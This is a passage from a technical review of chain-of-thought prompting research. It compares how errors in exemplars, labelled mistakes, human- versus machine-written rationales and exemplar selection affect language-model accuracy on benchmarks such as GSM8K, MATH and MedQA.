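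Li, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Nonlinear Transformers for Chain-of-Thought Inference*, did allow for mistakes. They analysed a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, with only one layer. The number of exemplars it needs to get every step right is proportional to

1 / (α τ ρ)²

Here α is the share of exemplars that resemble the new question, and τ is the probability that an exemplar follows the correct steps throughout. The third term, ρ, measures how much more common the correct result of a step is than the most common wrong result. Suppose a task has three steps, each with one possible wrong result. If the exemplars' accuracy per step falls from 90% to 70%, the formula requires about 11 times as many exemplars.

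In the paper's example, a model can learn the correct steps even from very poor exemplars. The task has two steps, and from one starting point each step in the exemplars is right 60% of the time. Different errors can lead to the same wrong answer, so only 44% of the exemplars end correctly and 56% end in one particular wrong answer. A model given only questions and answers will learn that wrong answer, however many exemplars it gets, but a model that is also given the steps can learn each one separately, because the right result is the most common one at every step.

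This depends on mistakes being random and in the minority. If most exemplars make the same error at a step, adding more reinforces it. The small transformer also has to learn the steps entirely from the prompt, whereas a large model can often use what it learned in training. So the formula probably predicts the direction of the effect in large models, especially on unfamiliar tasks, but not its size.

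Wang, Dong and Lei (2026), in *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*, found that showing the steps further reduces the number of examples needed when every step applies the same rule, as in adding column after column. One rationale with ten such steps gives the model roughly ten observations of the rule. This further reduction disappears if each step needs a different rule. They also concluded that noisy steps should usually increase the advantage of showing the steps, because uncertainty compounds on the way to the final answer. Zhou and colleagues found that false steps could eliminate the whole advantage on base 9, but they tested systematic errors, whereas the theory assumes random ones.

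Tong and colleagues studied mistaken instructions in prompts without rationales. They gave Qwen3-235B sums with a multiplication sign in place of every plus sign, but with the correct totals as answers. As the number of exemplars rose to 50, the sign had less and less influence on the output. When the wrong signs varied at random, their influence grew. This seems to contradict Yang's finding that consistent errors become more harmful with repetition, but the errors were in different places. A model can learn that "×" means "add" if the answers are right, but it may copy a false operation from a rationale into its own working.

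The evidence that varied errors persist is weaker than it looks. Tong's group measured how strongly the output responded to the signs, not how often it was right. Their theorem for varied errors shows only that an upper limit on the error stops shrinking, which doesn't prove that the error itself does.

### Errors in the steps or in the answer

*A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought* examines whether errors do more harm in the intermediate steps or in the final answers. Earlier theories mostly treated each step separately, with one model predicting the step from the question and another predicting the answer from that step alone. The paper calls this "Stepwise ICL" (in-context learning). In "Coherent CoT", a single model predicts the answer from the question and the step together. Real language models work more like this, since they can still use the earlier text when predicting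 the answer.

The researchers reduced the problem to a small regression. A question is a list x of d random numbers, the step z is a weighted sum of them, and the answer y is z plus random noise with variance σ². The weights change from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer them from the K exemplars. The model is a transformer with one layer of simplified attention, and the researchers assumed the form of its internal weights. For a new question x, it predicts

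ŷ = the average over exemplars of yᵢ × [(1 − w)(xᵢ · x) + w zᵢẑ]

where ẑ is its own predicted step and w is its reliance on steps. The stepwise method amounts to setting w at 1. The best value for the coherent method is

w = ((d − 1)σ² − 2) / ((d − 1)σ² + 2)

which is always below 1. The question therefore still contributes to the answer, and a mistake in the predicted step does less damage. Subtracting the paper's two error formulas shows that the coherent method's expected squared error is lower by about 16 / (K((d − 1)σ² + 2)). The advantage is real but shrinks as exemplars are added.

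The researchers then added random noise to one part of the exemplars at a time. They concluded that noise in the final answers has a negligible effect, while noise in the steps always has a larger one. But noise in the steps has no effect when d = 3 and σ² = 1, because the formula then gives w = 0 and the model doesn't use the steps.

The assumptions also favour this result because they make the step a noise-free version of the answer, so the answer adds no information once the model has the step. In real exemplars, the answer can still show how to interpret the question or what form the reply should take.

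Experiments on large models don't consistently support the ranking either. Wrong answers did more harm than false rationales in Yang's coin-flip test, and shuffled answers did the most harm in Zhang's. The idea that a model can use the question to recover from a bad step applies more easily to large models, because their input includes the question.

### Labelled mistakes, with and without explanations

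The same researchers took their theory as a reason to include explained mistakes in the prompt. After each question, their prompt gives a solution labelled as wrong, explains the error and then gives the correct solution. The theory doesn't predict that this will help, since it deals with unmarked errors, like those in NoRa. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, for ordinary exemplars and for the new ones.

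| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | Gemini Pro | DeepSeek 67B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolving ambiguous pronouns | 68.0 → 72.0 | 70.0 → 71.6 | 68.8 → 76.8 | 81.2 → 81.2 |
| Tracking seven swapped objects | 56.5 → 61.2 | 88.0 → 88.8 | 58.2 → 64.8 | 71.2 → 72.4 |
| Working out dates | 82.3 → 85.1 | 90.8 → 91.5 | 88.8 → 88.8 | 80.8 → 83.2 |
| Reading a table of penguins | 81.3 → 82.2 | 91.1 → 92.9 | 82.2 → 83.6 | 74.0 → 80.1 |
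| GSM8K | 81.0 → 83.4 | 92.7 → 93.0 | 80.8 → 81.3 | 83.9 → 83.4 |

Accuracy rose in 17 of the 20 cases, and the average gain across all 20 was 2.3 points. Most of the individual gains are small enough to be due to chance, but the overall pattern probably isn't. The new prompts are also longer, and the experiment did not control for length.

The choice of questions could matter more than the labelled mistakes. In a follow-up on the penguin task with different exemplar questions, GPT-4o mini's score with ordinary exemplars rose from 91.1% to 99.3%, a bigger change than any in the table. For the other three models in the follow-up, mistakes taken from models' own output worked better than invented ones. DeepSeek, for instance, scored 88.4% with mistakes from model output and 82.9% with invented ones.

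The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and the one they print is faulty. In the example problem, Jane visits a bookstore every month starting in October 2009, and the wrong solution puts her fifth visit in March. The explanation says that "5 months later" it should be February 2009, but the fifth visit is four months later, in February 2010.

Without the explanations, GPT-3.5's average gain across the five tasks fell from 2.9 points to 1.0, and it did slightly worse on the date and penguin tasks than with ordinary exemplars.

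Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion about explanations in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*. They tested seven models, including Llama 3 70B and WizardLM, on four maths datasets. The models had to solve problems, judge solutions and correct wrong ones. Every prompt had eight examples in one of three forms: correct solutions only, wrong and correct solutions side by side, or both solutions with an explanation of the error. Older models supplied the wrong solutions, and GPT-4 wrote the explanations.

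Pairs without explanations beat correct solutions alone in 85% of the comparisons and pairs with explanations in 88%. On solving new problems, the average advantages were 1.6 and 1.9 points, respectively. Prompt length doesn't seem to be the reason, since the pairs without explanations still did better more than 80% of the time when the researchers extended the ordinary prompt to 14 exemplars, making it about as long.

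GSM8K is the only dataset the two studies share, and there they disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

| GSM8K accuracy | Correct solutions only | Wrong solutions added | Wrong solutions and explanations added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, *A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought* | 81.0% | 82.9% | 83.4% |
| Average of seven models, Alazraki and colleagues | 71.4% | 75.1% | 72.6% |

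In both studies, wrong solutions helped even without explanations. Adding explanations raised the score by half a point in the first study, which could be chance, and lowered it by 2.5 points in the second. The first study's evidence for explanations comes mostly from tasks about dates, penguins and swapped objects, which the second didn't test. Perhaps a model can find the error in a school maths solution by comparing it with the correct one, but needs more help on other tasks. The studies also got their explanations from different sources, and neither compared handwritten ones with GPT-4's.

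Alazraki and colleagues also asked whether models could explain mistakes without having seen explanations. Four annotators with relevant expertise rated 300 explanations that models had written while judging GSM8K solutions, 100 for each type of prompt, on a scale of 0 (poor), 1 (fair) and 2 (good). The average rating was 0.68 when the prompt showed only correct solutions, 0.98 when it showed pairs without explanations, and 1.01 when it showed pairs with explanations. Adding explanations to the examples therefore barely improved the models' own explanations, which were only about fair on average in both cases.

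Stronger models had little to gain on easy problems. WizardLM's accuracy with unexplained pairs rose only 0.2 points from 91.3% on GSM8K, but 3.0 points from 59.1% on the harder algebra problems in AQuA. Current models would probably need much harder problems to show any benefit.

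## Human-written steps compared with machine-written steps

Since 2022, researchers have tested whether accuracy falls when a language model writes the rationales instead of a person, as it should if chain-of-thought prompting needs expert writing. Accuracy has usually stayed level or risen. But most of the experiments also changed the questions in the exemplars, so they don't isolate the effect of the writing.

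In *Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) varied the rationales in a prompt while keeping the questions the same. (This Google group is not the Wang group that studied invalid rationales.) For each of four language tasks, they took four to six training questions with human-written rationales. They left out one question at a time, showed PaLM 540B the remaining examples and had it write 1,024 rationales for the missing question. They discarded any rationale that ended in a wrong answer. Each new prompt replaced one human-written rationale with a randomly chosen machine-written one and kept everything else.

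Replacing a single human-written rationale with a machine-written one changed accuracy substantially, and the altered prompts often beat the all-human one. On three of the four tasks, e-SNLI, WiC and SST-2, prompts with human rationales did worse than prompts with none. The table gives PaLM's scores on these tasks and on QQP, which shows the same problem. The last column gives the scores with a remedy the researchers proposed.

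| Task | No rationales | Human rationales | Human rationales, vote over 40 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 85.8% | 81.0% | 88.4% |
| WiC (whether a word has the same meaning twice) | 67.6% | 65.2% | 66.9% |
| SST-2 (whether a sentence is positive or negative) | 94.6% | 87.8% | 91.1% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 71.3% | 74.2% | 78.4% |
| QQP (whether two questions ask the same thing) | 84.1% | 75.6% | 78.9% |

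PaLM's loss on WiC is small, but Codex lost 10 points on the same task, falling from 65.5% to 55.5%.

Wang, Wei and colleagues conclude that the quality of rationales matters a great deal and that the human ones were "sub-optimal". But they inferred quality from accuracy, without anyone rating the rationales separately. The machine-written rationales don't look better in the paper's printed examples. For a question about whether children who are smiling and waving can be frowning, the human rationale is "One cannot be smiling and frowning at the same time", and a machine-written one is "Smiling and waving is not frowning".

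Some of these tasks may not benefit from written steps, whoever writes them. The researchers suspect that questions like those in SST-2 and QQP are so common in training text that a model does best by answering directly. On e-SNLI, though, the particular rationales seem to have mattered. Accuracy was 87.1% when the researchers took a vote over the answers from 40 prompts, each with one rationale replaced, and 84.2% when the 40 prompts differed only in the order of the human exemplars.

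### Voting over many rationales

Since it is hard to tell in advance which rationale will work best, Wang, Wei and colleagues suggest not relying on any single one. Their remedy extends self-consistency, with a vote over 40 sampled answers for each question. In effect, this estimates the total probability of each answer across all the ways of reasoning towards it:

p(answer | question) = Σ p(rationale, answer | question)

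where the sum runs over possible rationales.

One study compared ordinary self-consistency, which keeps the prompt fixed, with a version that shuffled the exemplars and another that replaced human rationales with sampled ones. On e-SNLI, the three scored 88.4%, 89.0% and 88.8% respectively. Variety in the model's own reasoning therefore accounted for nearly all of the benefit, and replacing the human rationales in the prompt added very little. On WiC, however, replacing every human rationale raised the score to 70.8%.

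Voting more than made up for the loss from human rationales on e-SNLI, but only for part of it on SST-2 and QQP. Voting also still needs a few human rationales to start from, and the model tends to copy their style. If they all follow a pattern such as "The first… the second…", most of the rationales the model generates do too.

### Auto-CoT

In 2022, Zhang's group removed the human rationales altogether. In one method, the model solved eight questions similar to the new one using "Let's think step by step", and the results served as exemplars. With text-davinci-002 on MultiArith, this method scored 82.8%, compared with 86.2% for exemplars built from randomly chosen questions and 91.7% for handwritten ones.

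In one example of what can go wrong, a chef has cooked 8 of 15 potatoes, each potato takes 9 minutes, and the question is how long the rest will take. The similar exemplars were also about chefs and potatoes, and in each of them the model had given the total time instead of the time for the rest. It repeated the mistake and answered 135 minutes. With random exemplars, it correctly answered 63. One random exemplar also contained a mistake, which was to add 8 children to a restaurant bill of $35, but this was unrelated to the potato question.

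Zhang and colleagues checked whether this was typical. Without exemplars, the model got 128 of the 600 MultiArith questions wrong. With similar exemplars, it still failed on 46.9% of those 128 questions, compared with 25.8% with random ones.

They blame the errors in the machine-written rationales, because similar exemplars worked well on two datasets that came with human-annotated reasoning. Similar exemplars scored 48.0% on GSM8K and 39.7% on AQuA, compared with 47.6% and 36.2% for random ones. These gaps are small, however, and later work suggests that similar exemplars can mislead a model even when the rationales are sound, since two geometry problems, for example, can look alike but need different methods. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, gave models up to 128 exemplars with the datasets' own solutions. On maths and detective stories, the most similar exemplars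 did consistently worse than the least similar or unselected ones.

The model's errors also bunched together. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the MultiArith questions into eight groups of similar ones, the model got 52.3% of one group wrong. Their method, Auto-CoT, therefore takes only one exemplar from each group:

1. **Cluster.** A program turns each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then sorts the questions into as many clusters as the prompt needs exemplars, usually eight.
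2. **Pick.** It takes the question nearest the centre of each cluster.
3. **Generate.** The model solves that question after the prompt "Let's think step by step."
4. **Filter.** The program rejects the exemplar if the question is longer than 60 tokens or the rationale has more than five steps. For most maths tasks, the answer must also appear in the rationale. After a rejection, it tries the next-nearest question.

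The researchers argue that, if all the errors are in one cluster, taking one exemplar from each of the eight clusters gives a chance of over 87.5% that all eight are right. But 87.5% is the share of exemplars that would be right if the one from the bad cluster were wrong. That cluster has an error rate of 52.3%, so the chance that all eight are right is about 48% before filtering.

The filter never checks answers against known solutions, but it cut the average number of wrong rationales out of eight from 5 to 1.7 on AddSub, a set of simple arithmetic problems, and from 3 to 1.7 on GSM8K. One wrong rationale that got through is for a problem in which Sloane counts 100 customers on the first day and 150 on the second. The three-day total is 500, so the third day's count should be 250, but the rationale gives 500.

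Such mistakes seem to do little harm if they are varied. On MultiArith, Auto-CoT's accuracy did not fall significantly even when half of its exemplars had wrong answers. Wrong exemplars did more damage when they all came from the same cluster as the test question. This fits the results on altered prompts, where repeated mistakes misled models more than scattered ones.

The next table compares Auto-CoT with handwritten prompts on text-davinci-002.

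| Task | Standard prompting | Handwritten rationales | Auto-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 33.8% | 91.7% | 92.0% |
| GSM8K | 15.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% |
| AddSub | 83.3% | 81.3% | 84.8% |
| AQuA | 24.8% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| SingleEq | 82.7% | 86.6% | 87.0% |
| SVAMP | 65.7% | 68.9% | 69.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 79.5% | 73.5% | 74.4% |
| StrategyQA | 65.9% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| Joining last letters | 0.2% | 59.0% | 59.7% |
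| Coin flips | 57.2% | 97.2% | 99.9% |

Auto-CoT did better on nine tasks and tied on the tenth, but its average lead was only 1.1 points. On GSM8K, its 1.0-point lead was smaller than the standard error. It is fair to conclude that the two kinds of prompt did equally well.

Even that doesn't show that the model wrote steps as well as people did, because the prompts also used different questions. The handwritten prompt used the same exemplars for five of the six maths sets, while Auto-CoT took its questions from each set it was tested on. The choice of questions can change accuracy by more than the gaps in the table. In a separate test on MultiArith that used only exemplars with correct answers, questions near the centre of their clusters gave 93.7% accuracy and those furthest away gave 88.7%.

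Results on Codex were mixed. Handwritten rationales scored higher than Auto-CoT on MultiArith (96.8% to 93.2%) but lower on AddSub (84.6% to 91.9%). On GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues report 62.8% for Auto-CoT and 59.4% for the handwritten prompt, but Shum and colleagues report 63.1% for the handwritten prompt on the same model, which would erase Auto-CoT's lead.

### Choosing rationales by their results

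Unlike Auto-CoT, which doesn't need any correct answers, Automate-CoT (Shum et al., 2023) uses them twice. The model first writes a rationale for each of a set of questions, and the method discards rationales that end in a wrong answer, until it has a pool of about 100. It then uses correct answers again to search the pool for the combination that works best as a prompt.

To do this, it gives every place in the prompt a set of probabilities, one for each candidate exemplar. It draws several prompts T₁ to T_I at random from these probabilities, tries them on questions with known answers, and measures the loss L, which is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. The update for the exemplar t in a given place follows

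g = 1/(I − 1) × Σ (L(T_k) − average L) × ∇ log P(t)

where the sum runs over the I prompts. The method moves the probabilities in the opposite direction to g, so exemplars from prompts that did better than average become more likely. After five passes through 100 training questions, it keeps the combination with the highest accuracy on 100 validation questions.

Over 11 tasks, Automate-CoT, which uses machine-written reasoning steps, averaged 70.6% on text-davinci-002, compared with 68.0% for handwritten prompts. On Codex, it averaged 76.9%, compared with 74.2%. Using handwritten exemplars to generate the pool of reasoning steps made little difference on GSM8K, where accuracy was 49.7% when the model was first given them and 49.1% when it was prompted only with "Let's think step by step."

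Much of this success comes from the selection. Random combinations from the same pool varied widely in performance and often did worse than the handwritten prompt, although their average was higher on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA. With only 10 candidates in the pool, Automate-CoT did no better than the handwritten prompt, and sometimes worse, but it did better with 20 or more. The comparison included only one set of human-written rationales, so handwritten prompts might also come out ahead if people wrote many rationales and kept the best.

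Shum and colleagues call the pool "high-quality" because every rationale in it reached the right answer. This assumes that a model needs correct reasoning to reach a correct answer, which is often false on hard problems, as Lee and Hockenmaier's olympiad results show. Shum and colleagues also tested writing style, and found that eight exemplars did 2% better than versions rewritten in a worse style. But they had already selected the originals in a search for the best-performing prompt, so almost any edit might have lowered performance.

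Two other methods also choose rationales by their results. Ye and Durrett have the model label the questions used for tuning, so their method does not need to be given correct answers. They warn that untuned explanations written by non-experts may give mediocre accuracy.

*From Few to Many* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied prompts with dozens of exemplars on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. People supplied the questions and answers, and the model wrote the rationales. A few exemplars produced most of the benefit. On a task about ambiguous pronouns, the best 20 did almost as well as all 42, and on a shape-recognition task, the best 10 did at least as well as the worst 30. The paper's method, BRIDGE, shows the model the best exemplars and has it rewrite the rationales for the rest. This raised accuracy further, and could make use of rationales that had seemed useless before the rewrite.

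### Exemplars invented for each question

In *Are Human-Generated Demonstrations Necessary for In-Context Learning?*, Li, Wang and Li (2023) had the model write its own exemplars. The model sees the new question and writes a few similar questions with rationales and answers. A second prompt puts these, unchecked, before the new question. In the table, "none" means the model was asked to reason step by step without exemplars. MMLU and C-Eval are broad sets of exam questions in English and Chinese, and MATH is a set of competition problems.

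| Test | GPT-3.5: none | Human | Invented | GPT-4: none | Human | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 31.7% | 31.2% | 33.5% | 32.6% | 42.3% | 41.9% |
| GSM8K | 73.4% | 77.4% | 77.0% | 86.7% | 92.0% | 92.1% |
| ARC (science) | 84.1% | 87.9% | 86.9% | 90.2% | 95.1% | 96.2% |
| MMLU | 60.5% | 69.6% | 71.4% | 82.2% | 86.0% | 86.5% |
| C-Eval | 50.5% | 53.1% | 54.6% | 64.4% | 67.0% | 67.8% |

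Machine-written exemplars scored higher than human-written ones in seven of the ten comparisons, but never by more than 2.3 points. They usually helped a good deal compared with no exemplars, even though they add no information from outside the model. They may lead the model to use a suitable method, or they may set the format of the answer. Either explanation would fit the view that exemplars mainly bring out abilities the model already has.

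Two kinds of exemplar can produce similar average accuracy but different results on individual questions. On about 22% of the GSM8K questions, GPT-3.5 was right with one kind and wrong with the other. Some of these differences are probably chance variation in the model's output, but Li and colleagues take them as a sign that each kind has its own strengths.

The researchers also read the exemplars that GPT-3.5 invented for 40 GSM8K questions. All five exemplars were correct for 13 of the 20 questions it answered correctly, but for only 2 of the 20 it got wrong. This difference doesn't show that bad exemplars caused the wrong answers, because a model that can't solve a question will probably also struggle with the similar ones it invents. In three of the correct cases, all five exemplars were wrong. The researchers found that errors in such cases were often calculation slips or badly posed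 questions, while the basic reasoning was sound.

### Clinicians and GPT-4

Medicine is a better test of expert writing than school maths, because most people couldn't write the rationales. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared rationales written by clinical experts with GPT-4's own. GPT-4 answered 1,273 MedQA questions, written in the style of the US medical licensing exam, using prompts with five fixed exemplars. It scored 83.8% with the experts' rationales and 86.9% with its own, a gap of about 39 questions that is probably not due to chance alone.

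One exemplar question describes a runner with rib pain and asks which muscle would help to correct the problem. The expert wrote only that, of the four options, the pectoralis minor alone is attached to the third to fifth ribs. GPT-4's rationale is several times longer. It discusses a muscle that isn't among the options and contains the incorrect claim that the pectoralis minor can lower the ribs when the shoulder blade is fixed. The muscle raises the ribs in that position. A clinician should mark GPT-4's rationale down, even though it looks more thorough.

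To filter out bad reasoning, Nori and colleagues had GPT-4 write a rationale and an answer for each training question, and they discarded both if the answer was wrong. They acknowledge that faulty reasoning can still lead to the right answer.

"Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning? Case Study in Medicine" gives two possible explanations for why GPT-4 did better with its own rationales than with those written by clinical experts. GPT-4's rationales may suit its own strengths and weaknesses, or the experts may have made assumptions that don't hold for every question. The difference may also be due to length, because GPT-4's rationales were longer and had smaller steps. The experts had also written theirs for a different model, Google's Med-PaLM 2. Nobody asked clinicians to write longer rationales for GPT-4, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 explains medicine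 better than they do.

The comparison was part of the work on Medprompt, which combines machine-written rationales with two other techniques. For each new question, it finds the five most similar training questions, then has GPT-4 answer five times with the options in different orders and takes a vote. Medprompt scored 90.2%. When the researchers added the techniques one at a time, the machine-written rationales contributed most, at 3.4 points.

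### Whether models prefer their own writing

Recent experiments support the idea that a model's own rationales work well for it. Chung and colleagues compared the MATH dataset's solutions with rationales each model wrote itself, averaging the scores over five orderings of the exemplars.

| Model and subject | Exemplars | Dataset's solutions | Model's own rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 16 | 86.3% | 89.3% |
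| | 128 | 91.2% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 16 | 83.5% | 83.6% |
| | 128 | 86.9% | 88.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | 16 | 58.4% | 61.1% (all with wrong answers) |
| | 90 | 57.4% | 59.5% (all with wrong answers) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, geometry | 16 | 23.6% | 35.6% (all with wrong answers) |
| | 90 | 32.8% | 36.1% (all with wrong answers) |

For the geometry tests, the researchers chose rationales that had reached a wrong answer, and these still outperformed the correct solutions. Familiar phrasing evidently mattered more than a correct answer. Answer format may also have contributed to Llama's 12-point gain with 16 exemplars, because the test required an exact match and Llama's scores with the dataset's solutions varied a lot with the order of the exemplars.

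Chung and colleagues say that the advantage of a model's own rationales shrinks in stronger models, which would mean that such models can learn from rationales written by anyone. But when they repeated the experiment on a new set of exemplars, the stronger Qwen3-14B gained more from its own rationales than Qwen3-8B did, at every number of exemplars tested.

A model's own rationales weren't always the best for it. With 16 exemplars, Qwen3-8B scored 86.3% using rationales written by Qwen3-14B and 83.6% using its own. Qwen3-14B's rationales also led to better results with 32 exemplars, but with 128, Qwen3-8B scored 88.5% using its own and 81.2% using Qwen3-14B's.

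Another of their tests may help explain why the writer often makes so little difference. They replaced every exemplar's rationale with the one from the first exemplar, but kept the correct answers. With 16 geometry exemplars, this did not lower the scores of Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B. With 128, their scores fell by 1.3 and 2.5 points respectively. If 16 exemplars work as well with irrelevant rationales, better-written ones are unlikely to help much.

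### The work that remains for people

These methods replace different parts of the human work, and none of them comes free.

| Method | What people no longer have to do | What the method still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Voting (Wang, Wei and colleagues) | Search for the best wording | A few human rationales, and 40 outputs per question |
| Auto-CoT (Zhang and colleagues) | Choose exemplars and write rationales | A collection of questions, and a model that can solve most of them |
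| Automate-CoT (Shum and colleagues) | Write, choose and order rationales | About 200 questions with answers, and access to the model's probabilities |
| Explanation selection (Ye and Durrett) | Tune the explanations or label questions for tuning | A few human explanations, and unlabelled questions |
| BRIDGE (Wan and colleagues) | Write and choose rationales | Questions with answers, and many trial runs |
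| Invented exemplars (Li and colleagues) | Write anything except the instructions | A strong model, and extra output for every question |
| Medprompt (Nori and colleagues) | Write expert rationales | A training set with answers, and five outputs per question |

Machine-written steps save only a little work in school maths. Someone can write eight rationales in about an hour and use them on several datasets, whereas finding correct answers to 200 questions could take longer. Automate-CoT therefore saves work only if those answers already exist, as they do for most benchmarks and exams. Machine-written steps save more in medicine, because clinicians' time is expensive and old exam questions come with answers.

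Auto-CoT and invented exemplars scale most easily to new tasks, since they need no correct answers. Auto-CoT can also start without a full collection of questions. In one test, questions arrived in batches of 30, and the model answered the first batch without exemplars. From the second batch on, it used exemplars built from earlier batches and did about as well as with a handwritten prompt. The disadvantage is that nobody would notice if the model had misunderstood the task and filled the prompt with its own mistakes.

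All of these methods require a model that can produce usable rationales. Li and colleagues found that exemplars invented by the model did worse than human-written ones on weaker versions of GPT-3.5. In the main GPT-3.5 tests on MATH, the invented exemplars beat the human-written ones in five subjects but not in geometry. Human writing helps most clearly on tasks that the model can't yet do. GPT-3.5 could rarely solve base-9 sums without help, and in Zhou's repair method a handwritten exemplar worked much better than one taken from the few sums the model got right. Human-written rationales are therefore most useful where machine-written ones are hardest to get, which is also where writing them takes the most expertise.

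Reasoning models may not need exemplars, whether written by humans or machines. In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) found that o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, scored 96.0% on MedQA with no exemplars, compared with 90.2% for GPT-4 with Medprompt. Adding five exemplars lowered o1-preview's accuracy, but voting among several answers still helped. *From Harm to Help* reports a similar loss from exemplars in smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, even when the exemplars were R1's own reasoning.

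Larger prompts may give different results. With the dataset's solutions as exemplars, Qwen3-14B's geometry score in Chung and colleagues' main test rose from 66.2% with 16 exemplars to 73.1% with 128, and the model wrote 24% less reasoning of its own. This doesn't show whether either prompt is better than one with no exemplars. Since 128 worked solutions are far more than most people would write by hand, the only practical sources for a prompt that large are existing solutions and machine-written ones.

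## Weaker and stronger models compared

Written reasoning in the prompt made a large difference to the models of 2022. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), Cheng, Pan and colleagues examined whether it still helps newer models. They tested instruction-trained models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. They added two older models, LLaMA2-7B and Qwen-7B, for comparison. Every prompt, with or without exemplars, included instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box.

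The stronger models rarely did better with exemplars than without. The researchers chose eight exemplars in seven different ways, including at random, by similarity to the new question, by number of reasoning steps and by variety. None of these methods reliably beat the prompt without exemplars. When they also varied the number of exemplars for two Qwen2.5 models, the few sets that beat that prompt on GSM8K did so by about 0.2 points, or fewer than three questions. On MATH, nearly every set scored lower than the prompt without exemplars.

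LLaMA2-7B, Qwen-7B and the small LLaMA3.2-1B improved clearly with exemplars. But Qwen2.5-1.5B, a newer model about a fifth the size of Qwen-7B, scored highest without them, so size alone doesn't determine whether exemplars help. Cheng and colleagues think that newer models were trained on so many worked solutions that they no longer need exemplars in the prompt.

An experiment on the internal features of one such model supports this explanation by showing that the model could already reason and needed only a trigger. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer GSM8K questions directly, and it scored 24.5%. When they strengthened one internal feature at the start of its answer, it scored 73.3%, not far below the 79.3% it reached when instructed to reason.

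### A scoring fault that favoured exemplars

Some earlier comparisons overstated how much exemplars help. Common evaluation programs for GSM8K take the last number in the output as the model's answer, so a model that boxes the right answer and then keeps writing can be marked wrong. Cheng and colleagues show a case where the model correctly boxed 6 but the program recorded 12. Exemplars mostly prevent this error because each one ends with "So the answer is" and the boxed number, and a model that imitates them stops there.

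With a corrected program that reads the boxed answers, the score without exemplars rose above every score with them. This comparison was uneven because the researchers did not correct the few-shot scores. But when they compared ways of choosing exemplars, they used the corrected program for every score and got much the same result.

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, show how large the distortion can be. They used human-written solutions from GSM8K's training set as exemplars and scored the same outputs in two ways. With one exemplar, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.0% under a rule based on the dataset's answer format, and 86.9% when they used a second prompt to get the model's final answer. With 16 exemplars, the first score rose to 81.1%, which could be mistaken for better reasoning, but the second fell to 84.5%.

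They also averaged every result over ten runs, whereas Cheng's group ran each setting once. The table shows GSM8K accuracy for their three models. The last two columns give the best score from prompts with 1 to 16 exemplars.

| Model | Question alone | "Let's think step by step" | Human-written exemplars | Model's own solutions as exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B (specialised in maths) | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% | 85.5% |
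| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% | 91.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% | 84.4% |

The paper's text gives Qwen's best score with human-written exemplars as 83.4%, but its table gives 87.6%, so the loss from using them is about one point rather than five. Mathstral's loss is much larger, at almost 10 points. The cause must be something about the human solutions, probably their terse style, because Mathstral did well with exemplars that used its own solutions to questions from the same training set. The way the exemplars were written therefore still affected Mathstral's score, but even those that worked best for it did no better than a one-sentence instruction.

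*TEMPER* (2026) points the same way. On GSM8K, its open models averaged 74.9% with eight exemplars and 80.9% with only a request to reason.

### Better exemplars and masked ones

The usual exemplars may be too simple for strong models. To test this, Cheng and colleagues gave three Qwen2.5 models exemplars written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max. R1's exemplars are long and contain many self-checks. For example, its solution to a problem about two people doing a 360-piece puzzle includes a check that it has read the question correctly.

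These exemplars, which had better rationales, generally gave better results than the standard eight, but they mostly just brought the models back to their zero-shot level. They beat zero-shot prompting in a few settings, such as Qwen2.5-72B on MATH with six exemplars by Qwen2.5-Max. The models did not learn to check their work as R1 does.

The researchers then damaged the exemplars by replacing half of the tokens with "XXX", shuffling all the words, or replacing every word. Accuracy fell very little in most settings, and Qwen2.5-72B sometimes did slightly better with half the tokens masked than with intact exemplars. The researchers conclude that strong models tend to ignore exemplars and follow the instruction instead.

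The claim that models ignore exemplars is too strong, as the data behind it show. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B's scores with eight exemplars and with none differed by only one question. But it got 92 questions wrong only without exemplars and 91 wrong only with them, so the exemplars changed the outcome on about 14% of the questions. Models also did not ignore the 40 false rationales in the tests by Yang and colleagues, perhaps because these, unlike masked rationales, gave them a competing method to follow.

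The study has other limits. GSM8K and MATH are among the best-known benchmarks, so they are poorly suited to testing whether a prompt can teach a model anything. All the models were open, and none was a reasoning model. With 183 changed outcomes, the difference between the two Llama scores has a standard error of about one point, so a single run could easily miss a real benefit of that size.

### Reasoning models and developers' advice

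In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues write that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" their reasoning model's performance, and they recommend that users simply describe the problem and the output format they want. They give no figures with this advice. OpenAI similarly advises against chain-of-thought prompts for its o-series reasoning models, according to *From Harm to Help*.

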